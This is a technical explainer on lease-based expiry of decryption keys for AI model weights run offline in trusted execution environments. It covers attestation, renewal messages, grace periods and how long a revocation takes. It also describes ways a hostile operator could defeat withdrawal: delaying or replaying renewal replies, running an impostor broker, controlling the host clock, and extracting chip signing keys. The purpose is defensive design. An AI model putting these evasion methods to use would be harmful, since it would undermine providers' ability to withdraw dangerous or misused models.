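# Expiring decryption keys, lease renewal and trusted time for AI models run offline

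## What expires when a decryption key expires?

Most companies that build large AI models run them on their own servers and sell access over the internet. The customer sends a request and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up, stay with the company. Some customers, especially in regulated industries, have data they cannot send out and want the model to run next to it. According to Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control*, Google's Gemini models were to arrive on Dell servers in customers' own data centres in the second half of 2025, under a licence priced per server.

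Running an AI model offline puts its weights on a machine that the provider, the company that owns the model, does not control. The operator, the customer who owns and runs the machine, controls its power, network and host software. The provider can protect the weights by delivering them encrypted and releasing the decryption key only to software it has approved. It can also grant the key under a lease, a limited-term permission, so that the model stops unless the provider renews it.

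A provider may want a model back if someone discovers, months after delivery, a dangerous capability that earlier tests missed, or if the operator misuses the model or breaks the contract by reselling access. If the provider hosted the model, it would close the account. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An et al., 2025) describes a similar worry among firms that contribute specialised knowledge to language models. After the handover, such a firm still carries the legal risk of a leak but no longer has any say over who uses the material and for how long.

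### From encrypted file to running model

The arrangement depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a machine whose memory the operator's own software cannot read or alter. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), even the operating system's kernel cannot access that memory, and debugging tools do not work inside the TEE. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running there. The signature can be trusted because the signing key is kept in the hardware. NVIDIA, for example, fuses a private key into each of its current data-centre GPUs during manufacture, and no software or firmware ever has access to it.

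NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for running other companies' models this way, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing*, last updated in June 2026. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the order of events:

1. The provider builds a virtual machine image, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy stating which hardware and software may have the key.
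2. The operator launches the image.
3. A verifier sends a nonce, a random number used once. Software in the image replies with evidence about the processor, the GPU and the image itself, all tied to that nonce, so a recording of an earlier reply is useless.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the values it expects.
5. If they match, the key broker, the service that releases keys on the strength of attestation, sends the key into the TEE over a secure channel.
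6. The weights become readable in protected memory, and the model starts taking requests.

All these messages cross the operator's network. In the version that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the evidence includes a fresh public key whose matching private key exists only inside the TEE. The key manager encrypts the model key to that public key, so the operator cannot decrypt the message that carries it.

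### A key is a number

The key that arrives in the TEE is a number. In *Tessera* (2026), a hardware design for protecting weights on smaller devices, it is a random 256-bit string. The string doesn't include a date, so a key that decrypts the weights today will still decrypt them in ten years, on any machine, for anyone who has a copy.

A key cannot itself expire, but permission to use it can, provided that code enforces the time limit. Code inside the TEE has to detect that the term has ended, stop answering requests, and overwrite the key and the decrypted weights. If that code never runs, or gets the time wrong, the model keeps working after the term ends.

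It is tempting to think that the provider could get the same result by changing the locks. Large systems usually have two layers of key. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. Write *W* for the weights, *d* for the data key and *k* for the wrapping key. The system then stores two things:

- *W* encrypted under *d*, which is enormous;
- *d* encrypted under *k*, which is tiny.

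The layering is convenient because the provider can replace *k* without re-encrypting the large file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put today's largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter the file can run to terabytes. But replacing *k* with a new key *k′* only puts a new wrapper around the same *d*. Anyone who copied *d* beforehand can still decrypt *W* without either wrapping key. AWS warns users of its key management service that rotating the wrapping key does not re-encrypt any data or repair a compromised data key.

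Re-encrypting the weights under a new data key would not help much either, because the operator may have kept the old file, which the old *d* still opens. In *Tessera*, the developer generates one key per model, so a single leak would open that model's files wherever they are.

Destroying a wrapping key does work against someone who has never held the data key. *The Ephemerizer* (Perlman, 2005) applies this to stored documents. It proposes a server that creates keys, helps with decryption for a while, and destroys each key on a set date. A file due to expire on 8 November has its own key, wrapped under the server's key for that day. After that date, nobody can read the file's backups, however many survive. The scheme has low overhead. *File System Design with Assured Delete* (Perlman, 2007) calculates that one key per day for thirty years comes to about 10,000 keys, which all customers can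 share.

Perlman's 2007 paper describes a case similar to withdrawing a model. A spy ship carries encrypted data whose key can be unwrapped only with help from a server on land. If an enemy captures the ship, the owner tells the server to refuse. This works well if the ship's computers are off. But Perlman also wanted to avoid contacting the server every time someone opens a file, so in the main design the file system can unwrap its master keys once, at start-up, and keep them in memory. If the server refuses after that, the running machine still has the keys. Perlman notes that the system also doesn't stop a user from saving a decrypted copy. Preventing that would take a tamper-proof reader, which is roughly the role of a TEE for model weights.

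### The permission and the code that enforces it

The same gap appears with AI models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that keeping the key in a key manager changes the condition for decryption from "knowing the key" to "having authorization". The provider benefits because it can prevent decryption by cancelling the authorization, but only until the key manager releases the key. After that, the TEE has the key in its memory, and changing the key manager's policy does not remove it.

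NVIDIA's documents deal mostly with the moment a key is released. In one acceptance test in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the provider disables a model key. The expected result is that decryption fails "during boot or startup" and that the service does not run on stale access. The appendix specifies no mechanism for stopping a service that was already running when the key was disabled. The "emergency disablement" in NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, from the container-cluster version of the architecture, also works by stopping the release of keys. A lease would cover services that are already running, because the model has to obtain a renewal to keep running.

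Cai and colleagues describe a system that enforces permissions on adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a general model. The adapters are kept inside a TEE, while the general model stays on an ordinary GPU. The owner of an adapter writes a table of permissions. Each entry names a client and can set an expiry time or a maximum number of requests. The attestation includes a hash of this table, so the owner can check which rules the TEE is applying. When the owner sends a signed revocation, a routine in the software image overwrites every region of memory that may hold adapters, permissions or intermediate results. The TEE then issues a final attestation containing a revocation marker. If the owner receives no marker, they have to assume that the erasure failed.

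Cai and colleagues describe revocation as immediate, which is true once the request arrives, but the request has to pass through the operator's host. If the operator discards it, the owner is left with a missing marker and an adapter that still works. Only the expiry time can then end the adapter's use.

This approach does not seem to depend on the adapter being small. In NVIDIA's architecture, the provider supplies the entire software image, and NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* explains that any change to the boot chain or the inference server changes the measurements on which key release depends. If the provider put an expiry check in the image, an operator who removed it would have a different image, and the key broker would not release the key to it.

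The word "lease" comes from research on distributed file systems. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a system in which workstations keep local copies of files from a central server. Before changing a file, the server has to be sure that no workstation will go on using the old copy, but a workstation that has crashed or lost its connection can't confirm this. So the server grants each copy for a short term, ten seconds in the paper's example. To change the file, it asks every workstation holding a copy for approval. If one does not reply, the server waits until that workstation's term has run out, when it can be confident that the old copy is no longer in use, and then makes the change.

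A provider that stops hearing from a machine is in much the same position as that server, but it cannot make the same assumptions about the lease holder. Gray and Cheriton assumed that machines fail only by accident and that their clocks are roughly accurate. They noted that a workstation with a slow clock would keep using a lease after it had expired on the server's clock, but treated this as a rare fault. An operator who wants to keep a withdrawn model has a reason to cause that fault deliberately, so a lease on an AI model cannot rely on the host's clock.

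### Who controls what

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control and trust among several parties. Four of them matter for withdrawal.

| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, contents of the image, key-release policy | Defining the approved software | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Platform operator | Physical host, firmware, network, storage, launch | Availability and correct launch | Unencrypted weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
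| Enterprise data owner | Approved users, data handling, retention | Deciding what data may enter | Unencrypted weights, model keys |
| Key-release authority | Expected measurements, verifier policy, key manager | Applying the policy and keeping an audit trail | Administration of the host, by default |

A company that runs a model in its own building (the operator, as the term is used here) will usually be both the platform operator and the data owner. NVIDIA acknowledges that such a company can switch the machine off, block the network or refuse to start the virtual machine, and that confidential computing does not defend against any of this.

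An operator's ability to block the network or cut the power is a weakness for a customer who needs the service, but it does little harm to a provider who wants to withdraw a model, provided the design uses leases. If the provider relied on a stop command instead, the operator could block the network so that the command never arrived, and the model would run for as long as the machine did. Under a lease, blocking the network also blocks the renewal, so the model stops when the lease expires. Cutting the power does not help the operator either. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, which describes a hosted service built on the same kinds of processor, notes that the keys protecting a TEE's memory are generated inside the processor and destroyed when the environment shuts down. After a restart, the machine has to request the model key again.

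Honest operators bear the cost, because a broken cable produces the same silence as a hostile one.

The key-release authority in NVIDIA's sequence is a key manager on the customer's premises, into which the provider loads its keys and policy. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that the design does not cover. If the operator's staff administer the key manager, they could in principle keep approving a model that the provider has withdrawn. A lease is therefore effective only if the provider keeps the power to renew it, wherever the key manager is located.

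### If the TEE does not hold

Everything so far assumes that the TEE keeps the data key and the decrypted weights inside. If either leaks even once, the lease can no longer control use of the model, because the copy contains no code that checks it. *Trust & Threat Model* excludes side channels (leaks through timing, power use and similar signals), physical attack, and flaws in the inference software itself. Excluding physical attack matters more here than in a cloud, because the party with a motive to keep the model has the machine in its own building and as much time as it likes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's study on securing model weights calls for TEEs with protection against physical attack wherever theft of the weights would be especially dangerous.

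*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) starts from the same weakness, which is that hardware protects the place where a model runs but does not prevent misuse once a working copy has left. It proposes altering the model so that its accuracy falls to near-random guessing without an access key, which would make stolen weights less useful. However, the key can be copied just as the weights can, and a thief who takes both has a working model.

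### Three kinds of site

How well a lease works depends on how often messages from the provider can reach the machine. A connected site can contact the provider at almost any time, so the running model can renew its lease automatically at regular intervals. An intermittently connected site, such as a ship with a satellite link, has contact for some hours or days and then none. An air-gapped site has no outside network connection, so data enters and leaves on physical media.

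A key broker on the premises does not change which kind of site it is. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses attestation and key-management products from Fortanix, which sells its systems as an online service and for installation on the customer's premises. For air-gapped systems, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a local service that keeps cached copies of the expected measurements and of data on which certificates have been revoked. A machine can then pass attestation without an outside connection, and a local broker can release the key in moments. But the cached data is only as fresh as the last delivery, and the provider's decision to withdraw a model has to arrive the same way. If a courier visits every three months, a lease shorter than three months would stop the model between visits even when nobody wanted it stopped.

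## How does a running model renew its lease?

At a connected site, a renewal is a short exchange between the TEE and the key broker that repeats most of the steps that first released the key. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a draft standard published in September 2026 by the confidential-computing company OPAQUE, makes this exchange compulsory. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the manifest as a signed file that goes with the encrypted weights. It identifies the weights and lists the measurements (cryptographic fingerprints) of the serving software that may unlock them, along with the hardware evidence a machine must present. The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. Once the broker has released the key, the software holding it must renew its authorization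 at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving and wipe the key.

### One renewal, message by message

Suppose a machine's 24-hour lease is due for renewal. The runtime, the program that serves the model inside the TEE, first requests a challenge from the broker. The broker sends back a nonce, as it did before the first release.

The runtime then generates a new key pair, whose public key is called the transport key. It requests an attestation from the processor that includes the nonce and the transport key, adds evidence from the GPU if the policy requires it, and sends everything to the broker. The broker encrypts its reply with the transport key. If an operator uses its own program to forward a genuine runtime's evidence, that program cannot read the reply because it lacks the private key.

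The broker then decides whether to renew the lease. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists checks on the certificate chains that link the evidence to the chip makers, on the signatures, on revocation status and on freshness. The broker also compares the measurements with the accepted set in its own pinned copy of the manifest, because an operator could otherwise send a more permissive policy that someone had validly signed. Some brokers hand part of this work to another service. In Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation*, the broker relays the evidence to an attestation service, applies its own policy to the result, and only then fetches the secret from a key manager.

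At each renewal, the provider can enforce a new decision about what may run. It can remove a version of the serving software with a known vulnerability from the list of accepted versions, and machines still running that version will fail their next renewal. In WCM, this list is part of a manifest that both parties sign, so changing it presumably requires a new manifest and the custodian's agreement. The provider can also withdraw the model by telling the broker to stop all renewals for it.

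If the checks pass, the broker replies. At the first release, the reply contains the model key, sealed to the transport key. At a renewal the runtime already has the model key, so the reply needs to contain little more than the new term. An impostor broker can't fake a first release because it doesn't have the model key, but a renewal contains no secret, and anyone can encrypt a message to a public key. An operator could therefore set up its own broker and send itself permission every day to run for another 24 hours. To prevent this, the runtime has to verify the real broker's signature on every renewal. The verification key has to be part of the measured image, so that an operator who swaps it also changes the measurement.

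Samuel Ortiz describes how the open-source project Confidential Containers carries out the same sequence in three web requests. The first request returns the nonce. The second sends the evidence and a fresh public key, and returns a signed token. The third presents the token and returns the encrypted secret. The project's *Architecture* page describes the aim as a secure channel bound to fresh attestation evidence. A provider that used this protocol for leases would need to prevent the broker from accepting the same token day after day, because the broker would then be renewing leases on old evidence.

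Passing the checks shows which software the machine loaded, but not much about what has happened to it since. If an attacker takes over the runtime through a bug, the launch measurement stays the same and the renewal goes through. Approval also doesn't make software safe, and the Agentic AI Foundation notes that an approved program with a function for exporting weights still has that function. NVIDIA suggests that high-assurance deployments may call for source review, an outside audit or evidence of reproducible builds. The operator also has reason to want such a review, because the image contains the code that can shut down its service.

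### From active to erased

Between renewals, the runtime has to keep track of where it stands. Designs differ in detail, but five states cover most of them.

| State | What the runtime does | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Serves requests | The renewal time arrives: renewal due |
| Renewal due | Serves requests, asks the broker for a renewal, keeps retrying | A valid renewal: active. The lease runs out: grace |
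| Grace | Still serves and retries, and warns the operator | A valid renewal: active. The grace period runs out: lapsed |
| Lapsed | Refuses requests, overwrites the key and the decrypted weights | The overwriting finishes: key erased |
| Key erased | Has nothing left to serve | A new key release, with full attestation: active |

A signed stop order from the provider would move the runtime from any of the first three states directly to "lapsed". In a design without a grace period, the runtime goes from "renewal due" to "lapsed", which is how WCM's rule reads.

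The runtime for a large model should ask for a renewal before its lease expires. Gray and Cheriton discuss whether their workstations should renew early or wait until someone needs the file again. Renewing early saves the user a wait, but it puts more load on the server because idle workstations keep renewing too. For a large model, one short exchange per machine per day is hardly any load, while waiting for expiry would interrupt the service every time.

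The runtime also has to check the lease often enough. Gray and Cheriton's workstations needed a valid lease each time they read a file from their local copy. A model's runtime can likewise compare the elapsed time with the lease term before each answer, and again during long ones. A background timer that shuts the model down when it goes off is simpler, but if the timer process crashes, the model keeps running and nobody notices.

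When a lease lapses, WCM requires the runtime to wipe the key. The runtime could instead stop serving but keep the key, then resume when a late renewal arrived. Wiping means that an honest operator has to restart, with a new attestation, a new key release, and perhaps terabytes of weights to load and decrypt. The argument for wiping is that a machine that has lost its authorization may never regain it, and the operator would have unlimited time to attack a key left in its memory. The runtime must also wipe the decrypted weights, because the model can run from them without the key.

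### When does the new term start?

The provider and the runtime each keep their own idea of when a lease ends. For withdrawal to be reliable, the runtime must never stop later than the provider expects. Gray and Cheriton express the holder's side of this as a formula:

*t*<sub>c</sub> = max(0, *t*<sub>s</sub> − *d* − ε)

Here *t*<sub>s</sub> is the term the server granted, *d* is the time the reply takes to reach the holder, including processing at both ends, and ε is an allowance for disagreement between the two clocks. Subtracting *d* and ε from *t*<sub>s</sub> leaves *t*<sub>c</sub>, the term the holder can use. On their network, terms lasted seconds and messages took milliseconds, so *d* hardly mattered.

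The delay *d* matters a great deal when the operator controls the network and can make it as large as it likes. The runtime can't measure *d*, because it can record when it sent its evidence and when the reply arrived, but not when the broker granted the lease. The safe course is to subtract the whole interval from sending to arrival, which is at least as long as *d*, from the lease term. This is the same as counting the term from the moment the runtime sent its evidence.

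In symbols, let the runtime send its evidence at time *s*, let the broker grant a term *T* at time *g*, and let the reply arrive at time *a*. These always happen in the order *s* ≤ *g* ≤ *a*. The provider regards the lease as over at *g* + *T*. A runtime that counts from sending stops at *s* + *T*, which is never later. A runtime that counts from arrival stops at *a* + *T*, which is too late by exactly the delay of the reply, *a* − *g*. (This leaves out ε, which the runtime still has to subtract if its clock may run slow.)

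In the earlier example of a 24-hour lease, the runtime sends its evidence at 09:00 on Monday, and the broker approves it within a second. The provider's records now show that the machine will stop by 09:00 on Tuesday unless it renews again. The operator holds back the reply until 11:00, while the old lease keeps the model running. At noon the provider decides to withdraw the model and refuses all further renewals.

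- If the runtime counts from arrival, it runs until 11:00 on Tuesday, two hours after the provider believes it has stopped.
- If it counts from sending, the reply is worth only 22 hours by the time it arrives, and the model stops at 09:00 as expected.

A careless runtime could let a model run for days longer than intended. Suppose each lease lasts 24 hours, and the runtime retries every hour while it waits for a reply, keeping all its old requests open. If the broker answers each attempt, an operator could collect ten replies in a single day and deliver them one at a time, each just before the previous lease ran out. If the runtime counts each lease from the reply's arrival, those ten replies keep the model running for about ten days. Counting from when each request was sent prevents this, because all ten leases expire within 24 hours of the last request.

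Delaying the request doesn't help the operator. If the evidence leaves at 09:00 and reaches the broker at 11:00, the provider expects the model to run until 11:00 the next day, but the runtime stops at 09:00, so the operator loses two hours of the lease. An honest operator on a slow link loses time in the same way. If a reply takes three weeks to arrive by courier, a 30-day lease has nine days left on arrival.

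The broker can send the term as a length of time instead of an end date. Gray and Cheriton note that this is enough as long as the clocks' drift has a known bound. The runtime then doesn't need today's date, but it must measure how much time has passed since it sent the request, which is much harder when the operator controls the machine.

### Stopping by message and stopping by silence

The provider in the example could also have sent a signed stop message at noon on Monday. If the message had arrived, the runtime would have verified the signature and erased the key within moments, instead of running until the next morning. Cai and colleagues' system for adapters has such a revocation message.

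A hostile operator can block a stop message with a firewall rule, but blocking lease renewals only makes the model stop sooner. To keep a withdrawn model running under a lease, the operator would have to forge the broker's signature on a renewal. That requires the broker's signing key, which the operator shouldn't have.

File systems have used both approaches. Gray and Cheriton describe the later version of the Andrew file system, in which workstations kept their copies of files indefinitely and relied on the server to notify them of changes. If the server couldn't reach a workstation, it made the change anyway, and the workstation could go on using the old data. To limit the damage, workstations checked in with the server every ten minutes.

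For system files that many workstations read and few people change, Gray and Cheriton propose that the server regularly broadcast an extension of everyone's leases on those files. When a file is about to change, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the old leases to run out. It doesn't need replies, or even a list of the workstations that hold copies. A model provider can't broadcast renewals, because each one responds to a particular runtime's attestation, but it can also withhold renewals and wait for the leases to run out. Even if it has lost all record of which machines hold leases, it only has to remember the longest term it granted, plus any grace period, and wait that long. Gray and Cheriton use the same method for a server that restarts after a crash.

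A provider would do well to use both, because a stop message is fast when the operator cooperates and the lease sets a limit when it doesn't. It also helps if the broker answers a withdrawn machine with a signed refusal, so that an honest operator knows the connection works and the model has been withdrawn. But a hostile operator can discard the refusal as easily as a stop message. The runtime then treats the broker as unreachable and enters its grace period. The provider therefore has to assume that an operator can always use the full grace period. With a 24-hour lease and six hours of grace, a model withdrawn just after a renewal could run for another 30 hours.

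### What OPAQUE has tested

WCM is new, and the public evidence for it mostly concerns software logic. OPAQUE released the specification as a developer preview, with a Python toolkit and 91 conformance tests. The tests cover manifest signatures, the decision to release a key, custody of the key at runtime, and the lineage of derived models. Pogorelec reports that the tests are divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. All 91 passed when OPAQUE ran them, but the Agentic AI Foundation describes that run as a self-test, not an independent certification.

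The public demonstration is simpler. It creates a manifest, signs it with both parties' keys, and requests the model key from the broker twice. The broker releases the key when given the approved measurement, but when given a changed one it refuses and reports that the measurement is not in the accepted set. Pogorelec points out that the broker and the workload run in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The demonstration loads no model and uses no TEE.

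This leaves three gaps. The first is that the conformance tests check processor attestations against synthetic certificate roots, so they show how the code responds to evidence but can't show that any chip protects a key. The second is that the tests skip cryptographic verification of the GPU, although a large model's decrypted weights are in GPU memory most of the time. OPAQUE says it has run the key-release exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud, which narrows both gaps somewhat. The third gap is that running this exchange doesn't test making a machine lapse on real hardware.

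The remaining gap, erasure, is the most serious for a lease. A Python program can set its state to "wiped" while copies of the key are still in memory, and the Agentic AI Foundation concedes that this state change does not prove that production memory has been cleared. A provider that wanted proof would need something more, perhaps a final attestation like the one Cai and colleagues' system produces after overwriting its memory.

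WCM also leaves the choice of clock to the deployment team, which has to connect the renewal rules to the serving loop and to a suitable time source. If the team uses the host's clock, the operator can keep the lease from ever expiring, and all 91 tests could still pass. The provider therefore has to settle which clock to use before it approves the image.

Even a perfect implementation could not distinguish a genuine chip's signature from one made with a signing key extracted from the chip, a limit that Pogorelec calls sharp. An attacker with such a key could imitate a TEE in ordinary software, pass every check, and receive the model key in readable form. The attacker would then have no reason to renew. OPAQUE refers to published research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

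### How video licences renew

Streaming services face a similar problem on a much larger scale, since their films play on devices that viewers own. Widevine, Google's system for protecting video, has licence fields for most of the states in the table above, which Microsoft's *Media Services v3 with Widevine license template overview* lists. The renewal delay is how long the player waits before it first asks for a renewal. The retry interval is the time between attempts if that request fails. The renewal recovery duration is the grace period in which playback may continue while renewal keeps failing.

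The sample values in the documentation are short. *License renewal*, a guide from the video licensing provider Axinom, shows a delay of 180 seconds and a recovery window of 20 seconds. Axinom's *License configuration* has a fuller sample, with a delay of 300 seconds, a recovery window of 60 seconds, a retry interval of 10 seconds and a total licence duration of an hour, but renewal is switched off. If it were switched on, a player with those settings would first contact the server after five minutes, retry every ten seconds, and stop playing at about six minutes if it got no response, well before the hour was up.

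Other video systems have less built-in support for renewal. According to Axinom, Microsoft's PlayReady has none, so the player must open a new session and request a new short-lived licence each time. Apple's FairPlay supports renewal only if the player's developer writes the code to trigger it. Bitmovin's *enableDrmLicenseRenewRetry* describes a player option that retries failed renewal requests at growing intervals, up to a maximum number, and warns that playback may still be interrupted if the server is still unreachable when the licence expires.

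Office software tends to renew much earlier in the term. *Renew Interval*, from the licensing-tool maker Revenera, gives the example of a week-long licence that the device tries to renew after 15% of the term, or about 25 hours. If the server is down, the device has almost six days to keep trying before the licence expires. In the Widevine samples, by contrast, the first attempt comes when the renewal delay ends, and retries use up the recovery window. Revenera warns that its setting has no effect unless the client software reads the value and acts on it. The same is true of a renewal cadence written into a manifest.

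Widevine's recovery window lets a film keep playing when the licence server has problems, but a player can't distinguish a broken server from a network cable the viewer has unplugged. In both cases the viewer gets another 20 or 60 seconds of film. A model's grace period has the same weakness, and it may have to last hours or days to be useful during a real outage.

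## How long should a lease and its grace period be?

A provider must choose the lease term *L*, the interval *R* at which the runtime renews, and the grace period *G*. These determine how long a connection can be down before the model stops and how long a withdrawn model can keep running.

### Two formulas

The figures below assume that the model gives full service during the grace period, the runtime keeps retrying failed renewals, and the model's clock is accurate. A slow clock would lengthen all of them. Under these assumptions, the model can run for *L* + *G* after a successful renewal without further contact.

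The time left when a link breaks depends on when the lease was last renewed. The model has the whole *L* + *G* if the link breaks just after a renewal, but only *L* − *R* + *G* if it breaks just before the next renewal is due, because *R* has already passed. The link could break at any point, so the operator can count only on the smaller figure.

The same reasoning applies when the provider decides to withdraw the model and refuses all further renewals. So:

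- the model survives any outage shorter than *L* − *R* + *G*;
- a withdrawn model runs for between *L* − *R* + *G* and *L* + *G* after the decision.

With a 24-hour lease, a renewal every 6 hours and a 12-hour grace period, a runtime that renews at midnight on Sunday night has a lease until midnight on Monday night and a grace period until noon on Tuesday. If the link breaks just before the next renewal at 06:00 on Monday, the model runs for another 30 hours. If the provider withdraws the model just after the midnight renewal, it runs for another 36 hours. If the provider withdraws it at a random time, it runs for another 33 hours on average.

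These results depend only on the sum of *L* and *G*, so a 36-hour lease with no grace period would give the same ones. Shortening *R* lengthens the outage the operator can count on surviving, without increasing the longest revocation delay. If the runtime renews every hour, the operator can count on surviving 35 hours without contact, and the longest revocation delay is still 36 hours. If it waits until the lease has almost expired, the operator can count on little more than the grace period. Frequent renewal also speeds up withdrawal at a cooperative site, because the runtime receives the broker's signed refusal within *R*.

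### Why outage tolerance and revocation delay are the same

Suppose two machines run the same software and last renewed their leases at the same moment. At one site, a digger cuts the network cable. At the other, the operator hears that the provider has withdrawn the model and unplugs the cable. Neither runtime receives anything more, so both stop at the same time. If the provider wants the first machine to keep running for 30 hours without contact, the second will also run for 30 hours.

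A better protocol would not help, because the argument depends only on the operator's ability to block every message. The argument would fail if the provider had a channel the operator could not block, but the machine is in the operator's building.

A list of revoked permissions doesn't help either. Legant, a small software project for access tokens, has the issuer publish a signed list of revoked tokens, which other programs fetch at intervals. By default, a program that can't get a fresh list goes on accepting tokens until they expire, so an operator can block the list and keep using revoked tokens until then. A stricter setting refuses tokens when the list is stale, but then the maximum age of the list works like a lease term. A draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, treats the two as equivalent. In its example, a token or a revocation list valid for one week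 lasts through a day-long outage, but a user keeps access for several days after an administrator removes it.

### What an hour of delay costs

API Evangelist (2026), a blog about programming interfaces, repeats a formula for the harm caused by slow revocation. It multiplies the time revocation takes by the rate of accepted actions and the average irreversible impact of each one. If nobody can honestly estimate the impact, multiplying the first two terms still gives the number of actions at risk. At 100 actions a second, a 15-minute access token allows 90,000 actions, and the 36 hours in the example above allow almost 13 million.

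According to the blog, AI agents have changed what counts as a short delay. In thirty seconds, a person can take two or three meaningful actions, while an agent can make hundreds of tool calls. A provider should therefore base *L* + *G* on what the model does at each site. A week might be tolerable for a model that helps a few clerks search an archive, but far too long for one that directs thousands of agents.

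### What can the model do during the grace period?

If the model stays fully available, a grace period is a lease extension with a warning to the operator. The provider can instead restrict what the model does during that period.

**Reduced service.** NVIDIA licenses software that lets virtual machines share a GPU. According to its *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine starts at full capability even without a licence. If it still has none after 20 minutes, the software caps the display at 15 frames per second and slows programs that use the GPU for computation. After 24 hours, the cap falls to 3 frames per second and those programs stop working.

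A model's runtime could cap the number of requests in the same way. At a tenth of the normal rate, a 12-hour grace period allows as many answers as 1.2 hours of full service. The cap helps if the harm grows with the volume of use, but not if a single answer can cause it. The runtime should also count the grace period from the last renewal. NVIDIA's software counts from start-up, which seems to give an unlicensed machine another 20 minutes of full performance after every restart.

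A milder restriction is to mark the output. One licence-checking library documented on docs.rs adds a visible watermark seven days after expiry and stops working after 30 days by default. A watermark may embarrass an operator into renewing, but it doesn't limit what anyone can do with the model.

During the grace period, the runtime could finish sessions that are already open and refuse new ones. This suits agents, because stopping one halfway through a database change can do more damage than letting it finish. Sessions need a maximum length, or an operator could keep one open for the whole grace period and give it new work.

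A grace period can provide no service at all. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google service that helps programs agree on, for example, which of several servers is in charge. When a program's lease runs out without a reply, Chubby's software on that machine blocks the program's calls and waits through a grace period. If contact returns in time, the session continues. Sirraya Labs' *Lease-CAP*, a design for access permissions, has a similar "stale" state in which the verifier refuses access until the holder has synchronised.

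A model's runtime could likewise stop answering during the grace period and wipe the key and the weights only when it ends. The grace period then doesn't extend the time for which anyone can use a withdrawn model, but it doesn't help users work through a longer outage either. It only spares the operator a full restart after a short fault, a benefit that Burrows also notes for services that are slow to start. The key stays open to attack during the grace period.

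### Can two clocks avoid the trade-off?

Another option is to keep the grace period on the provider's server. *Two-Clock Fail-Closed Entitlement Engine* (Assuncao, 2026) describes a common flaw in licensing software. The customer's machine stores a token that lets the product run while the vendor's server is down. The token lasts as long as the grace period, often days, so a customer can keep using the product until the token expires, even if the vendor has revoked the licence.

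Assuncao's design separates the two purposes. An availability clock on the vendor's server determines how long the customer's activation stays in good standing, and it resets with each heartbeat. A revocation clock limits how long the token on the customer's machine lasts, and the signing service refuses to issue a token for more than 24 hours. When the product checks in, the server checks the state of the activation, the list of revoked tokens and the customer's usage limit, in that order, before issuing a new token. After a revocation, the product can run for at most one token lifetime, even if the grace period is much longer.

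In the formulas, *L* is 24 hours and *G* on the machine is zero. With hourly renewal, the product keeps working through an outage of up to 23 hours, and a revoked copy runs for at most 24. Setting the server's grace clock to two weeks would change neither figure, because a disconnected machine cannot reach the server. On the second day of an outage, honest customers also lose the product.

The design is therefore still subject to the trade-off, which it settles at 24 hours, and it uses "grace" to mean something else. The server's grace period presumably matters once contact returns, when a customer who has been out of contact for ten days could get a new token at once instead of activating again. It could also cover a late payment, since the machine and the server can still communicate. A long grace period in such cases doesn't lengthen the revocation delay, because the server can end it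 at any time.

The cap on the signer is worth copying for AI models. If the broker's signing code cannot grant more than a fixed term, a sales manager who promises a customer a long grace period cannot accidentally lengthen the revocation delay.

### Settings in use

Chubby's lease and grace period are short because its machines are close together and its faults are brief. The main server extends each lease by 12 seconds by default, and the grace period is 45 seconds. The server normally holds each renewal request until the old lease has almost run out, so *R* is nearly as long as *L*, and a session depends almost entirely on the grace period to survive a fault. The grace period mostly has to cover the loss of the main server, after which the remaining servers elect a new one. Burrows reports that two recent elections took 4 and 6 seconds and that some took as long as 30, so 45 seconds leaves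 some margin. An overloaded server may grant longer leases to reduce the number of renewals.

Windows is at the other extreme. Organisations that buy it in volume run a Key Management Service (KMS) host, which activates their computers. According to Microsoft's *KMS Activation Timing and Discovery*, an activation lasts 180 days and each computer tries to renew it every 7 days. If an attempt fails, the computer retries every two hours. After 180 days without a successful renewal, a 30-day grace period begins.

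Microsoft loses little by setting such long terms, because KMS isn't designed to withdraw activation quickly. Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning* requires the host to be on the customer's own network, and the host activates desktop computers only after at least 25 machines have requested activation. Microsoft would have trouble stopping one customer's renewals quickly even if the term were a day.

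| System | *L* | *R* | *G* | Outage it is sure to survive | Longest run after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubby session (calls blocked during grace) | 12 s | nearly 12 s | 45 s | about 45 s | 57 s |
| Worked example | 24 h | 6 h | 12 h | 30 h | 36 h |
| Windows KMS | 180 days | 7 days | 30 days | 203 days | 210 days |

NVIDIA's licence server uses lease lengths closer to what a model provider might choose. The default is one day, and the permitted range is ten minutes to seven days, according to an administrator's blog, terenceluk (2021). A shorter lease can keep customers from running out of licences, because virtual machines that lose power without shutting down properly can otherwise keep theirs checked out for seven days (NVIDIA, 2025). For a separate token that authorises clients to request licences, NVIDIA sets a default of one hour and a maximum of 24. A shorter term for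 this token improves security because the server checks clients more often, but the extra checks reduce performance.

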